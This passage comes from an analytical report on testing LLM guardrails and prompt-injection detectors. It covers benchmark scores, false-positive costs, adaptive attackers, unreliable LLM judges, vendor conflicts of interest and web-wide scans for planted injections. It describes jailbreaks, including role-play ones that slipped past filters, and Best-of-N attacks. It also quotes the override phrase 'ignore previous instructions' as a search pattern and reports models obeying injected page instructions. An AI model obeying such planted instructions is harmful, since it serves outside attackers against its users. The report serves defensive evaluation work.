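A more direct way to test a detector on unfamiliar material is to write new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), a preprint from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tests ten guardrail models that classify requests as safe or harmful. It uses 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones.

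Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy over all the prompts, 85.3%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, which is the 57.2-point drop Young reports.

The two sets also differ in their share of benign prompts, but this explains little of the drop in accuracy. Over a third of the public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so accuracy on the new set almost entirely measures how many harmful prompts the model catches. The paper's totals imply that, on harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public ones and about a third of the new ones. The margin of error on the new set, which Young puts at 8.2 points, is also far too small to explain the drop.

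It is less clear what the drop means. Young suggests that public prompts may have been in the model's training data, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts are also different in kind, with many presenting a request as part of ordinary professional work. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database. Some companies would want a chatbot to answer that question, so part of the drop may reflect disagreement about which requests are harmful. Young also wrote prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, so 33.8% is not an estimate of accuracy against the attacks that companies typically receive.

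Young proposes choosing guardrails by how little their scores drop on new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best by that standard, falling only from 56.2% to 49.7%. But it started from a lower score, and it misclassified about a third of benign prompts. A company would do better to compare the error rates on new prompts themselves.

### New subjects and new formats

A single score for unfamiliar data can hide whether a detector missed more attacks or raised more false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026) measured the two separately in *PIDS-Bench*, published in *IEEE Access*. They trained three detectors, five times each, and also tested four that others had released.

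The best of the three detectors, which used a language model called DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on held-out data and flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts in that data. Shire and Kim then tested it on 872 benign prompts from public collections that mention security, system prompts or similar subjects, and it flagged 31% of them. A simple keyword matcher, which caught only 3.5% of attacks, flagged 23% of a larger set of such prompts, so security vocabulary alone is probably enough to cause many of the false alarms.

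Shire and Kim tried every threshold, but none gave any of the three detectors both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the security prompts. In one training run, about a third of the benign prompts in the larger set scored above 0.9, as high as obvious attacks. Adding harmless security prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts that the researchers had written, but not on prompts from public collections. A developer who tested only on the researchers' prompts would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. The security prompts are deliberately difficult, so a company whose users seldom discuss security should expect a false-positive rate much lower than 31%.

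Errors on unfamiliar subjects differed by field. DistilBERT, a smaller model, caught only 43.5% of attacks in programming tasks but flagged little harmless code. In law, it caught 99.2% of attacks but also flagged 25% of harmless texts, and this false-alarm rate varied a lot between training runs. A detector can therefore miss attacks in one department and block legitimate work in another when their subjects are unfamiliar to it.

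New formats mainly caused false alarms. Shire and Kim embedded prompts in structured data, surrounded them with other text, or preceded them with a line that looked like a system instruction. The DeBERTa detector flagged 81% of benign prompts after these changes. However, the prompts came from the difficult security set, where it flagged 38% even before the changes.

In practice, a company has to choose a threshold before it knows what the inputs will look like. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, a preprint from the University of Portsmouth, imitated this by setting each detector's threshold once, at a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, and keeping it for every other test:

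| Result at the fixed threshold | ProtectAI v2 | PromptGuard 2 (larger) | PromptGuard 2 (smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions in documents that change how the model answers missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Benign documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
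| Benign prompts with suspicious words flagged | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

The miss rates range from 1% to 97%. For ProtectAI v2, a threshold meant to produce false alarms on 1% of benign texts produced them on 40% of documents. The detector would not have worked well at any threshold, because it gave clean documents higher scores than injected ones more often than not (its AUC was between 0.42 and 0.44). Liu found the same problem on BIPIA, the source of these documents, with an AUC of 0.32.

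Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack. "Severity" is the average of one minus the attack score over all missed attacks, so it is near 1 when the detector rates them as almost certainly safe. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. This follows almost automatically from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028, although Biswas presents it as the main finding. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so severity could not have been lower than about 0.97. With thresholds this low, a company can't find the missed attacks by sending borderline scores to a human reviewer, because many attacks score as low as ordinary benign texts.

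A second result concerns calibration, which is how closely a detector's scores match the real share of attacks. For the larger PromptGuard 2 on documents with scams and misinformation, the usual calibration error was 0.06, which many people would take as a sign of reliability. For the attacks alone, it was 0.91. This is the base-rate problem again. The test had 778 benign documents and 60 attacks, so a useless detector that gave every document a score of zero would have had a calibration error of only 0.07.

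### Attackers who respond to the detector

All of these tests use fixed attacks. The inputs differ from the training data because a company works in another field or a tool returns results in another format, not because someone changed them to get past a detector. A company can prepare for this kind of shift by testing detectors on its own documents.

An adaptive attacker changes its attacks in response to the detector. If a guardrail stops injected invoices from working, the attacker tries something else, so the attacks the company receives next month will differ from those it would have received without the guardrail. A fixed benchmark can't contain these attacks because they depend on the defence. Since late 2025, tests with adaptive attackers have found that good scores on fixed attacks are weak evidence of resistance to a determined opponent. Fomin cites one test in which researchers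 bypassed twelve recent defences.

Liu therefore describes the study's detection rates as upper bounds. That is right for an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it, but the detection rate across everyone who attacks a company could be higher, because some attackers may copy old prompts from the internet that are easier to catch than those in a benchmark. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker.

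How much protection a high detection rate gives depends on who is attacking. Willison, in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, argues that "a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless", because an attacker looks for the few attacks that still work and needs only one to steal private data. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. An attacker who learns from each failure could need far fewer attempts.

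But not all attackers behave like this. If someone sends the same email to 10,000 companies and never follows up, a filter that stops 99% of such emails could prevent almost all of the resulting incidents. So "worthless" seems too strong for the average company, though it may be about right for one that has something a skilled attacker particularly wants.

The usual reply is that the filter should be only one layer of defence. Google described this approach for its Gemini assistant in June 2025. It trains the model to resist injections, uses classifiers to remove malicious content from emails and files, and adds instructions that remind the model to keep to the user's task. Gemini also doesn't display images from external addresses, which an attacker could use to send data out, and asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. Google argues that together these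 measures make attacks harder and more expensive, and push attackers towards methods that are easier to notice, but it gives no figures for their effect on incidents.

Layers of defence help most when they fail on different attacks. If the attacks that pass the filter also look reasonable to users, asking them for confirmation adds little. But blocking external images doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker get data out through images.

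Willison was responding to an earlier Google post, which also recommended combining defences. He agreed that a single complete solution looked unlikely, but did not think heuristic defences would be enough to deploy such agents responsibly. Both sides therefore accept that a detector is not enough, but they disagree about whether an agent that can read private data and communicate with outsiders is acceptable when one of its main protections sometimes fails. A more accurate benchmark would not settle this, because the answer depends on how many persistent attackers there are and how much damage they would do.

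### Experiments with human attackers

To include attackers who adapt, researchers can recruit people to play them. In a capture-the-flag exercise, participants try to break into a prepared computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. In *Control effectiveness*, Erola, Axon and colleagues (2021) used this format at Oxford to study conventional security controls. They wanted a better way to judge an organisation's residual risk, the risk that remains once its controls are in place. This risk also matters to insurers, and guardrail buyers want to know something similar.

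The format has a large statistical advantage because the organisers don't have to wait for an attack. Suppose they randomly assign participants to attack an email agent with or without a guardrail, and half succeed without it and a fifth with it. By the formula used earlier for comparing organisations, about 36 participants per group would be enough to detect the difference. A study of yearly incidents would need thousands of companies per group.

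An exercise in which people try to attack an AI agent would cover more of the path from attempt to harm than a set of labelled texts does. Participants can see what the agent does, change their approach and look for a route that the guardrail doesn't cover. The exercise can therefore show whether attackers switch from emails to shared documents, which a detector benchmark can't. However, the organisers decide who takes part, how long they have and what the agent can access. A guardrail that delays every attacker by six hours would block every attack in a four-hour exercise, but might make little difference to a criminal who has a month.

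A bad result in the laboratory is easier to interpret than a good one. A detector that misses 98% of simple, fixed attacks at a tolerable false-positive rate is unlikely to do better against someone trying to evade it, so a company with similar inputs has good reason to reject it. Horizon-Labs' 82.2% on AgentDojo is a reason to prefer it to PIGuard for a similar agent, but it doesn't show that the detector would prevent 82.2% of incidents, or even half.

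Laboratory tests don't show how many incidents a detector would prevent, partly because a benchmark counts every attack equally. On the BIPIA benchmark, Liu found that nearly all the detectors missed most injections that ask the model to do a harmless, unrelated task. These misses lower the detectors' scores but probably cause no incidents, while missing one instruction to transfer money could cost a company more than missing a thousand harmless ones.

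The frequency of attacks matters just as much. Suppose a detector stops 80% of the attacks that would otherwise cause damage. It prevents 0.08 incidents a year at a company that would suffer one such attack in ten years, and eight a year at a company that would suffer ten a year. The benchmark score is the same for both companies. The hundredfold difference comes from the number of attacks, which can be learned only from records of systems in use.

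## Comparing one guardrail product with another

A company that can't find out how many incidents a guardrail would prevent may still want to know which of two products is better. Published scores rarely show this, because the vendors may have tested different versions at different thresholds and may define "unsafe" differently. Even if a tester measures both products the same way, the better choice can depend on how many attacks the buyer receives.

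### When the ranking depends on the base rate

Suppose product A catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2%, and product B catches 70% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A company handles a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A misses 10 attacks and blocks about 20,000 harmless requests, while B misses 30 and blocks about 1,000. A therefore stops 20 more attacks but blocks about 19,000 more harmless requests, or about 950 for each extra attack stopped. A is the better choice only if one missed attack does more harm than blocking about 950 harmless requests.

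If 10,000 of the million requests are attacks, A stops 2,000 more attacks than B, while the number of extra false blocks hardly changes. A is now better if a missed attack costs more than about 9 false blocks. For any base rate b, the break-even point is:

false blocks per extra attack stopped = (FPR_A − FPR_B) / (TPR_A − TPR_B) × (1 − b) / b

To use this, the company needs to know the average cost of a missed attack, including the majority that do no damage. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 injected emails caused damage without a guardrail. If each incident costs $50,000, the average missed attack costs $1,000. With 100 attacks per million requests, A is better only if a false block costs less than about $1.05, perhaps a minute or two of an employee's time. With 10,000 attacks per million, that limit rises to about $106.

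Which of two guardrail products has the higher F1 score can depend on how common attacks are. On a benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and benign requests, product A has an F1 of 0.94 and product B has 0.82. With 100 attacks per million requests, B scores higher, with 0.12 to A's 0.009.

A and B could be the same detector at two thresholds. If the company raised A's threshold until A flagged only 0.1% of benign requests, and A still caught 75% of attacks, A would be better than B for every buyer. A comparison at default thresholds can't distinguish these possibilities, because its results depend partly on the settings each vendor chose.

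### Different policies and different measures

Guardrails also differ in what they are meant to block. In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrail models against more than 150 real policies, including the EU AI Act, social networks' rules and companies' codes of conduct. They extracted rules from the policies, had language models write texts that break those rules, and created harmless texts on the same topics. Two of the nine authors are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company, but none of its products was tested.

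Meta's LlamaGuard 4 had an F1 score (out of 100) of 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on the EU AI Act. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 0 on finance, presumably because it wasn't designed to recognise insider trading or money laundering. So if one vendor tests its product on malware requests and another on financial fraud, their scores for detecting "unsafe content" measure different things.

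The product's version matters too. On rules from the EU's data protection law, LlamaGuard 2 scored 64.4 and LlamaGuard 4 scored 6.0. But on Instagram's rules, the average score rose from 29.4 for the first version to 60.5 for the fourth. A buyer who finds a score for "LlamaGuard" therefore needs to know which version and policy it refers to.

Some of the scores are also less impressive than they look. Half the texts in GuardSet-X are unsafe, so a coin toss would have an F1 of about 50, and a guardrail that flagged everything would score 67. The small version of LlamaGuard 3 averaged 48.5 and the larger one 42.3, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that larger guardrails aren't always better. But the small version's results imply that only about half the texts it flagged were unsafe, the same as if it had flagged texts at random. On cybersecurity, the larger version scored 81.6 and the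 small one 51.8, but a company that chose by average F1 would have picked the small one.

A guardrail's position in the pipeline can also reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues ran nine kinds of jailbreak against a Llama 3 model, and on average 23.7% succeeded without a guardrail. The original Prompt Guard, which checks inputs, let 59.7% of attempts through, while Llama Guard, set up to check outputs, let through 22.5%. But the share of attempts that both got past the guardrail and drew a harmful response was 16.3% with Prompt Guard and 22.5% with Llama Guard, so Prompt Guard protected the system better.

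The pass-guardrail rate treats input and output checks differently. An input check fails whenever it passes a malicious prompt, even if the model would refuse to answer, but an output check fails only if it passes a harmful response. The model's refusals therefore lower the rate for output checks. Llama Guard's 22.5% is only slightly below the 23.7% that succeeded with no guardrail.

Combining several measures into one score doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues averaged five measures with equal weight: the two rates above, the false-positive rate, added delay and memory use. GuardReasoner, used as an input check, had the lowest attack success rate (13.5%) but ranked last of the 13 configurations overall, mainly because it was slow and needed a lot of memory. Prompt Guard ranked first, but if a company has memory to spare and leaves that measure out, Prompt Guard falls to fourth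 and WildGuard, used as an output check, rises from fourth to first.

### A comparison of three cloud platforms

Some of these differences disappear if one tester runs all the products on the same prompts with the same underlying model. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports a test of this kind on the guardrails built into three large cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and could gain customers if the built-in guardrails look inadequate.

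The researchers switched on every relevant filter at its strictest setting. They used 1,000 benign prompts, including code reviews, mathematics and general questions, and 123 jailbreaks from a public benchmark. They chose these jailbreaks because human reviewers had found that they worked in earlier tests. They tested input filters and output filters separately:

| Result | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
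|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts blocked by the input filter, of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Jailbreaks blocked by the input filter, of 123 | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Jailbreaks refused by the model, input filter off | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Further jailbreaks blocked by the output filter | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Jailbreaks that produced a harmful response | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Platform 3's input filter caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2's, a difference that could easily be chance, but it blocked 125 more benign prompts. Even if the difference in detection is real, by the formula above, with 100 attacks per million requests, Platform 3 is better only if a missed attack does more harm than about 77,000 false blocks. That threshold depends on the benign prompts used in the test. Of the 131 that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematical questions, so a company whose users never ask mathematical questions would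 probably see fewer false alarms.

Platform 1's input filter looks much worse than the others. It missed 51 jailbreak prompts, most of which used role-play. Only 5 of those prompts led to a harmful answer, because the model refused or gave a harmless reply to the rest. The filter's exact result is uncertain, since Unit 42 reports 65 prompts blocked and 51 missed, which adds up to 116 instead of the expected 123.

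If the model's own refusals count as successes, the three systems stopped between 95% and 99% of the 123 jailbreak prompts. But the model refused 109 of these without help, so only 14 tested the output filters. The filters caught 9, 13 and 8 of those 14. With so few prompts, even the gap between 13 and 8 could be due to chance.

Unit 42 kept the platforms anonymous to avoid bias, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them. The tests also ended before 10 March 2025, so vendors have had more than a year and a half to change their filters. The study is more useful as evidence of how much built-in guardrails can differ, and of how much a test can overstate a guardrail's effect by counting the model's own refusals.

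### When a language model marks the test

Unit 42 could get most of its results by counting the filters' decisions. In tests of whole systems, testers must also decide whether each response was harmful or broke a rule, and they often use a language model to do this.

In the chatbot test described earlier, NVIDIA tested three layers of its own guardrails, which together raised the share of policy violations detected from 75% to 98.9%. Content moderation alone raised it to 83.0%, adding jailbreak detection raised it to 89.1%, and topic control accounted for the rest. The average response time rose from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds, mostly because of content moderation.

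NVIDIA has an interest in showing that each layer helps. It also wrote the test, and the size of each layer's gain depends on how many interactions of each kind the test included. With fewer off-topic requests, for example, topic control would have added less. NVIDIA doesn't report a false-positive rate for any configuration, and a chatbot that refused every request would have detected 100% of violations. NVIDIA calls the rise in detection from 75% to about 99% a 33% improvement, but it could equally have reported a 96% fall in undetected violations.

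NVIDIA recommends giving the judge clear rules, running it several times and checking some of its decisions by hand. A simple model shows why errors matter. Suppose attacks truly succeed at a rate of p. The judge correctly flags a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. The measured success rate is then:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge counts a share s of successful attacks as successes, and wrongly counts a share f of failed attacks as successes too. If s and f are the same for two products, the measured difference between the products is the true difference multiplied by (s − f). For example, if attacks succeed 20% of the time against one product and 5% against another, a tester whose judge has s = 80% and f = 20% measures 32% and 23%. The ranking is right, but the better product seems to stop only about 28% of the attacks that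 succeed against the other, when it actually stops three quarters of them. If the judge is guessing, s and f are equal and both products get the same score.

If the judge's errors differ between products, the ranking can reverse. One guardrail might replace a harmful response with a short refusal, while another lets the model give a long, evasive answer that the judge often mistakes for a harmful one. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time against the evasive system and 10% against the refusing one, and the judge catches 80% of harmful responses from both. If it wrongly flags 25% of the evasive system's harmless responses and 10% of the refusing system's, the tester measures success rates of 28% for the evasive system and 17% for the refusing one. The safer product looks much worse, and, as with unequal reporting rates, a larger test wouldn't help.

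Automated judges seem to make large errors on responses to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a preprint by researchers in Munich and Montreal, compares four judges' verdicts with more than 6,000 human labels. The responses came from four language models under several kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were often close to chance. One judge's accuracy on responses to plain harmful requests was 45% for a Llama model and 58% for a Gemma model. Another judge's AUC on the Llama model's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have helped much.

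On a balanced set, s − f equals twice the accuracy minus one. A judge that is 54% accurate would therefore make a true difference of 15 percentage points look like 1.2 points.

However, this probably overstates how badly judges perform in an ordinary product test. To save effort, the researchers asked people to label only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless response in the set, and plain refusals that any judge would recognise were mostly missing. For the same reason, the study can't show how often judges miss harmful responses.

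The selection matters less for the study's other main finding, that some attacks seem strong because the judge's false alarms count as successes. An attack called Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and counts as successful if the judge flags a single response. With that many attempts, even a low false-alarm rate can make a failed attack count as a success. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. A guardrail tested against such an attack would be recorded as failing many times when it hadn't.

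Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they often gave the same wrong answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each harmful request before counting an attack as successful. To compare products, testers would also need people to label a random sample of each product's responses, including those the judge did not flag. Otherwise, testers can't tell whether the judge's errors differ between products.

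Human labellers and AI judges also need to use the same definition of a successful attack. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o scored the response 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the human labellers in the preprint treated any score of 3 or more as harmful. A response with some useful instructions and many caveats could therefore count as a success for the guardrail in the first test and a failure in the second.

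### Who runs the comparisons

Most people who compare guardrails have something to sell. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used human labels to compare their company's product, DKnownAI Guard, with guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. Their product came first, catching 96.5% of risks and correctly passing 90.4% of benign inputs. The result may still be right. But a false-positive rate of 9.6%, the best in the comparison, would block about 96,000 of every million harmless requests. That would make the product unusable for many companies, unless the benign inputs in the test were much harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

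A vendor can also benefit from a benchmark it had no part in writing, because it can choose which results to advertise. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian models hold six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. One of the top three is the 5-billion-parameter model that misclassified about a third of benign prompts in Young's tests. In GuardSet-X, a 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian was among the five strongest models on ordinary texts, but attacks designed to fool guardrails got past it 92.8% of the time, compared with 19.8% for WildGuard.

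This kind of selection can mislead buyers even if every published number is correct. Suppose five products are equally good, and chance decides which comes first on each of ten independent benchmarks. Each vendor then has an 89% chance of winning at least one, and can advertise that result. Real benchmarks aren't independent and products aren't equally good, but detector rankings change enough between benchmarks to give vendors plenty of results to choose from.

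Licence terms can further bias which test results are published. Some database vendors have long used "DeWitt clauses", which forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. A guardrail vendor with such a clause could allow favourable results to be published and block the rest.

Companies that sell guardrail tests also have a commercial interest in the results, since a test that finds no weaknesses is hard to sell. *Mindgard launches GuardBuster to test AI guardrails* (Salivio, 2026) describes a product that attacks a customer's guardrails and adapts to their defences. This addresses a weakness of fixed benchmarks, which do not adapt, but Mindgard benefits if the attacks succeed.

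Vendors are also helping to decide what a good test is. F5 sells AI security controls, and its *Setting the standard* (2026) says there are no widely accepted, rigorous standards for testing them. In *F5 Collaborates with AWS and Microsoft on NSS Labs Research Paper*, published by CIO Influence, F5 announces that it, Amazon and Microsoft contributed to a framework for testing guardrails. Their advice is valuable because they know how the products work, but Amazon and Microsoft also sell guardrails and would do better under a test that favours their own designs.

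### What a fair comparison would fix in advance

Antivirus testers have dealt with similar conflicts for years. Their standards body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), includes both testing laboratories and security vendors. AMTSO's draft *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (June 2026) adapts some antivirus testing practices to products that protect AI agents.

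One of these practices concerns malware samples that no longer work, for instance because the attacker's server is gone. A product that ignores such a sample hasn't missed a threat. The draft likewise says that an attack on an agent should normally count only if it causes harm in the same environment with the security product switched off. Preferably, the tester checks this before and after the test, in case a model update has stopped the attack from working. Under this rule, Unit 42's output-filter test would have had 14 valid attacks instead of 123.

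The draft also distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the product, and alerts from prevention. If a guardrail raises an alert but the agent still forwards the invoices, the product has detected the attack without preventing it. A product gets full credit for stopping the harm at any point, so one that blocks the outgoing email scores as well as one that removes the injected instruction. This avoids the pass-guardrail rate's bias between input and output checks.

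AMTSO counts a request for the user's approval as prevention, which seems too generous because the request works only if the user says no. A fair test would need to specify how the simulated user responds, or measure what real users do.

Testers should also record the versions and settings of the model, agent and product, disclose where the attacks came from, and avoid giving too much weight to attacks supplied by any one vendor. Because a model can respond differently to the same input, the draft recommends repeating each test and reporting how the results varied.

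At least one laboratory, SecureIQLab, has planned a similar independent comparison. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) follows AMTSO's existing protocol for antivirus tests and lets vendors review and dispute their results. SecureIQLab describes the method as non-commissioned and lists 32 scenarios. These range from prompt injection to floods of requests and invented citations, so a buyer who mainly worries about prompt injection through emails would need the results for each scenario. The plan also has an opt-out policy. If vendors who expect to do badly can leave, the remaining products will look better than the market as a whole, so the tester should at least publish who left and when. The plan contains no results, and it excludes standalone firewalls for agents.

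AMTSO leaves several choices to the tester that can decide which product wins. Before seeing any results, the tester should publish:

- the policy that defines an unsafe input, response or action, with examples of borderline cases;
- the thresholds, and whether vendors may tune their products to the test environment;
- the false-positive rates at which the test will compare detection, preferably including some well below 1%;
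- who or what judges the outcomes, and how many of those judgements people will check for each product;
- the number of attacks and benign inputs;
- the main measure, and how any combined score weights the others.

The number of inputs usually gets too little attention. By the formula used earlier to compare organisations, a test needs about 680 attacks per product to distinguish detection rates of 90% and 85%. It needs about 23,500 benign inputs per product to distinguish false-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, a difference of 1,000 false blocks per million requests. Testing both products on the same inputs can reduce these numbers, but Unit 42's 1,000 benign prompts would still be far too few.

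Such a test would compare how well the products protect under controlled conditions, not how many incidents their users have. Insurers, by contrast, have used their customers' claims to compare email and VPN products. The test also can't show that one product is best for all buyers. But if it reports detection rates at several false-positive rates, each company can work out which product suits it, as long as it has some idea of how many attacks it receives.

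## Records of attacks and blocks from live systems

Two kinds of record can give a company some idea of how many attacks to expect. Researchers have searched the public web for planted injections, and vendors publish telemetry, which is data their products collect automatically while customers use them. Unlike benchmarks, both come from systems in use. But web scans count attempts, and telemetry mostly counts how often a detector flagged something as an attack, so neither shows how many attacks did damage.

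### Searching a billion web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for instructions aimed at AI systems. Running a machine-learning detector on so many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and searched for exact matches.

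Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers therefore sorted the matches, often in groups of near-identical ones, and kept those that worked as an instruction to an AI system, not as a quotation or explanation. But they counted every match in an HTTP header as an injection, because such phrases are unlikely to be there by accident. HTTP headers are lines of information that a web server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. Counting them all seems reasonable, but as trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* points out, it means that the reviewers checked the largest category least thoroughly.

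The researchers also retrieved 3,346 snapshots from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet:

| Source | Phrase matches | Confirmed injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 178 | 155 |

Together, the three sources contain about 15,300 confirmed injections on 11,700 pages. In Common Crawl alone, 9,676 of the 1.2 billion addresses had a confirmed injection, or about 1 in 124,000. By host (roughly, by website), the rate was 285 in 24.8 million, or about 1 in 87,000. Including the Censys and Shodan snapshots would overstate prevalence, because the researchers retrieved only those that already matched a phrase. The host rate would look seven times as high.

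The page rate also depends on a few site owners. In the combined data, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. Two hosts account for 1,463 of the pages, all of which contain variations on a request to tell a story. A single owner could noticeably change the rate by editing a site-wide template.

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. The search misses injections in other languages, in images, in disguised text or in wording the researchers had not anticipated. It also misses pages behind a login and sites that show the injection only to AI agents. The method also affects which kinds of injections are found. The researchers found that 99% of them contain an instruction to abandon the model's task, but so do many of the search phrases. These injections would make a poor test set for a detector, because a simple filter with the same 3,963 phrases would catch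 all of them.

### What the instructions ask for, and whether models obey

Few of the injections would cause a security incident if an AI system followed them. The largest group, 8,894 injections, is meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly through requests for useless output such as random numbers. About 4,100 are instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 are meant to expose bots, for example by getting any AI to include a certain word in its reply. (An injection can belong to more than one group.) Another 157 contain commands such as one to delete a database. Only 13, on ten pages, are meant to extract secrets or the system's instructions. Even if all ten pages came from Common Crawl, that would be one page in 120 million.

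Some of these texts may not be attacks. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, an article about injections on live websites, begins with a note telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. If that note had contained one of the search phrases, it would have met Khodayari and colleagues' definition of an injection, even though it protects the reader's agent. A guardrail that blocked the page because of the note would count it as a blocked attack.

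Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow injections by drawing 100 distinct ones at random and asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate, 8%, was for small models that received the page as plain text. The closed-source models, such as OpenAI's, followed it in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

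Across all the models, the rate varied greatly with the format, from 3.9% for plain text to 1.1% for HTML (the page's source code) and 0.2% for the server's raw response. Plain text removes the markup that shows an instruction was hidden. Failed runs explain some of the difference, because long pages exceeded the models' input limits in about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones. But excluding those runs only raises the rates to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so they don't seem to be the main explanation.

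The models in this experiment had no tools, so one that obeyed could do nothing worse than write a bad summary. An agent that can send email might obey more or less often, and obeying could do much more harm.

### Google's scan and the 32% rise

Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each containing two to three billion pages. It first looked for phrases common in prompt injections, then used its Gemini model to classify each match as part of the document's subject or suspiciously out of place, and finally had people review the results. Like the phrase search above, this method misses unusual wording. It can also miss an injection that Gemini misclassifies as part of an article, and Google doesn't say how often that happens.

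Most of what Google found was harmless or commercial. Some site owners had hidden pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others wanted AI summaries to add useful context or promote their business, or wanted AI tools to stay away from the site. One page was set up to send AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the user's files, but most looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. It saw little use of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

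Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this is hard to interpret without absolute numbers, which it doesn't give. A rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance. Chance couldn't explain a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 if the pages were independent of one another, but they may not be, since a single site owner can add hundreds. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive. If prevalence stayed the same, an edition with three billion pages would contain 50% more injections than one with two billion.

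### Why an agent meets a different rate

At the average rate of one injected page in 124,000, an agent that read 20,000 randomly chosen pages a day would meet one about every six days. An agent that mostly reads well-known sites should meet fewer, because Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates on sites ranked below 100,000th.

Other agents will encounter far more injections. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates of injections, even among fairly popular sites, partly because anyone can post there. If a recruitment agent reads 200 applications or listings a day and 1 in 500 contains an injection, it will encounter one every two and a half days on average, although it reads only a hundredth as many pages as the first agent.

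The rate also depends on how the agent reads a page. At least 45% of the injections from Common Crawl were in HTTP headers. If an agent's software passes only the text of the page to the model, those injections never reach the model or a guardrail that scans the model's input.

Neither scan covers email or private documents, and Google's leaves out most social media, which Google plans to study separately. These gaps matter more than the others for the email agent discussed at the start. An attacker can email an instruction to a chosen recipient instead of planting it on a website and waiting for an agent to visit. The number of injected emails a company receives therefore depends on who wants something from it, and a scan of the public web provides almost no information about that.

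### What vendors' figures count

Vendors' products run inside customers' systems, so vendors can see some of the traffic that web scans miss. To interpret a figure from such a product, a reader needs to know what total it is a share of, who the customers are and how often the product's classifier is wrong.

Check Point, a security company that sells protection for AI systems, publishes some of the most detailed figures. Its *AI Security Report 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) reports that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% "of everything observed" in May. The company's online summary gives nearly 1% "of observed prompts". The chart accompanying the figure plots a median detection rate, with separate lines for long and short prompts, so the 1% could also be the share of long prompts that the detector flagged. On that last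 reading, if long prompts are 5% of all prompts, the flagged long prompts would be 0.05% of the total rather than 1%. It is also unclear whether the median is over customers, days or something else.

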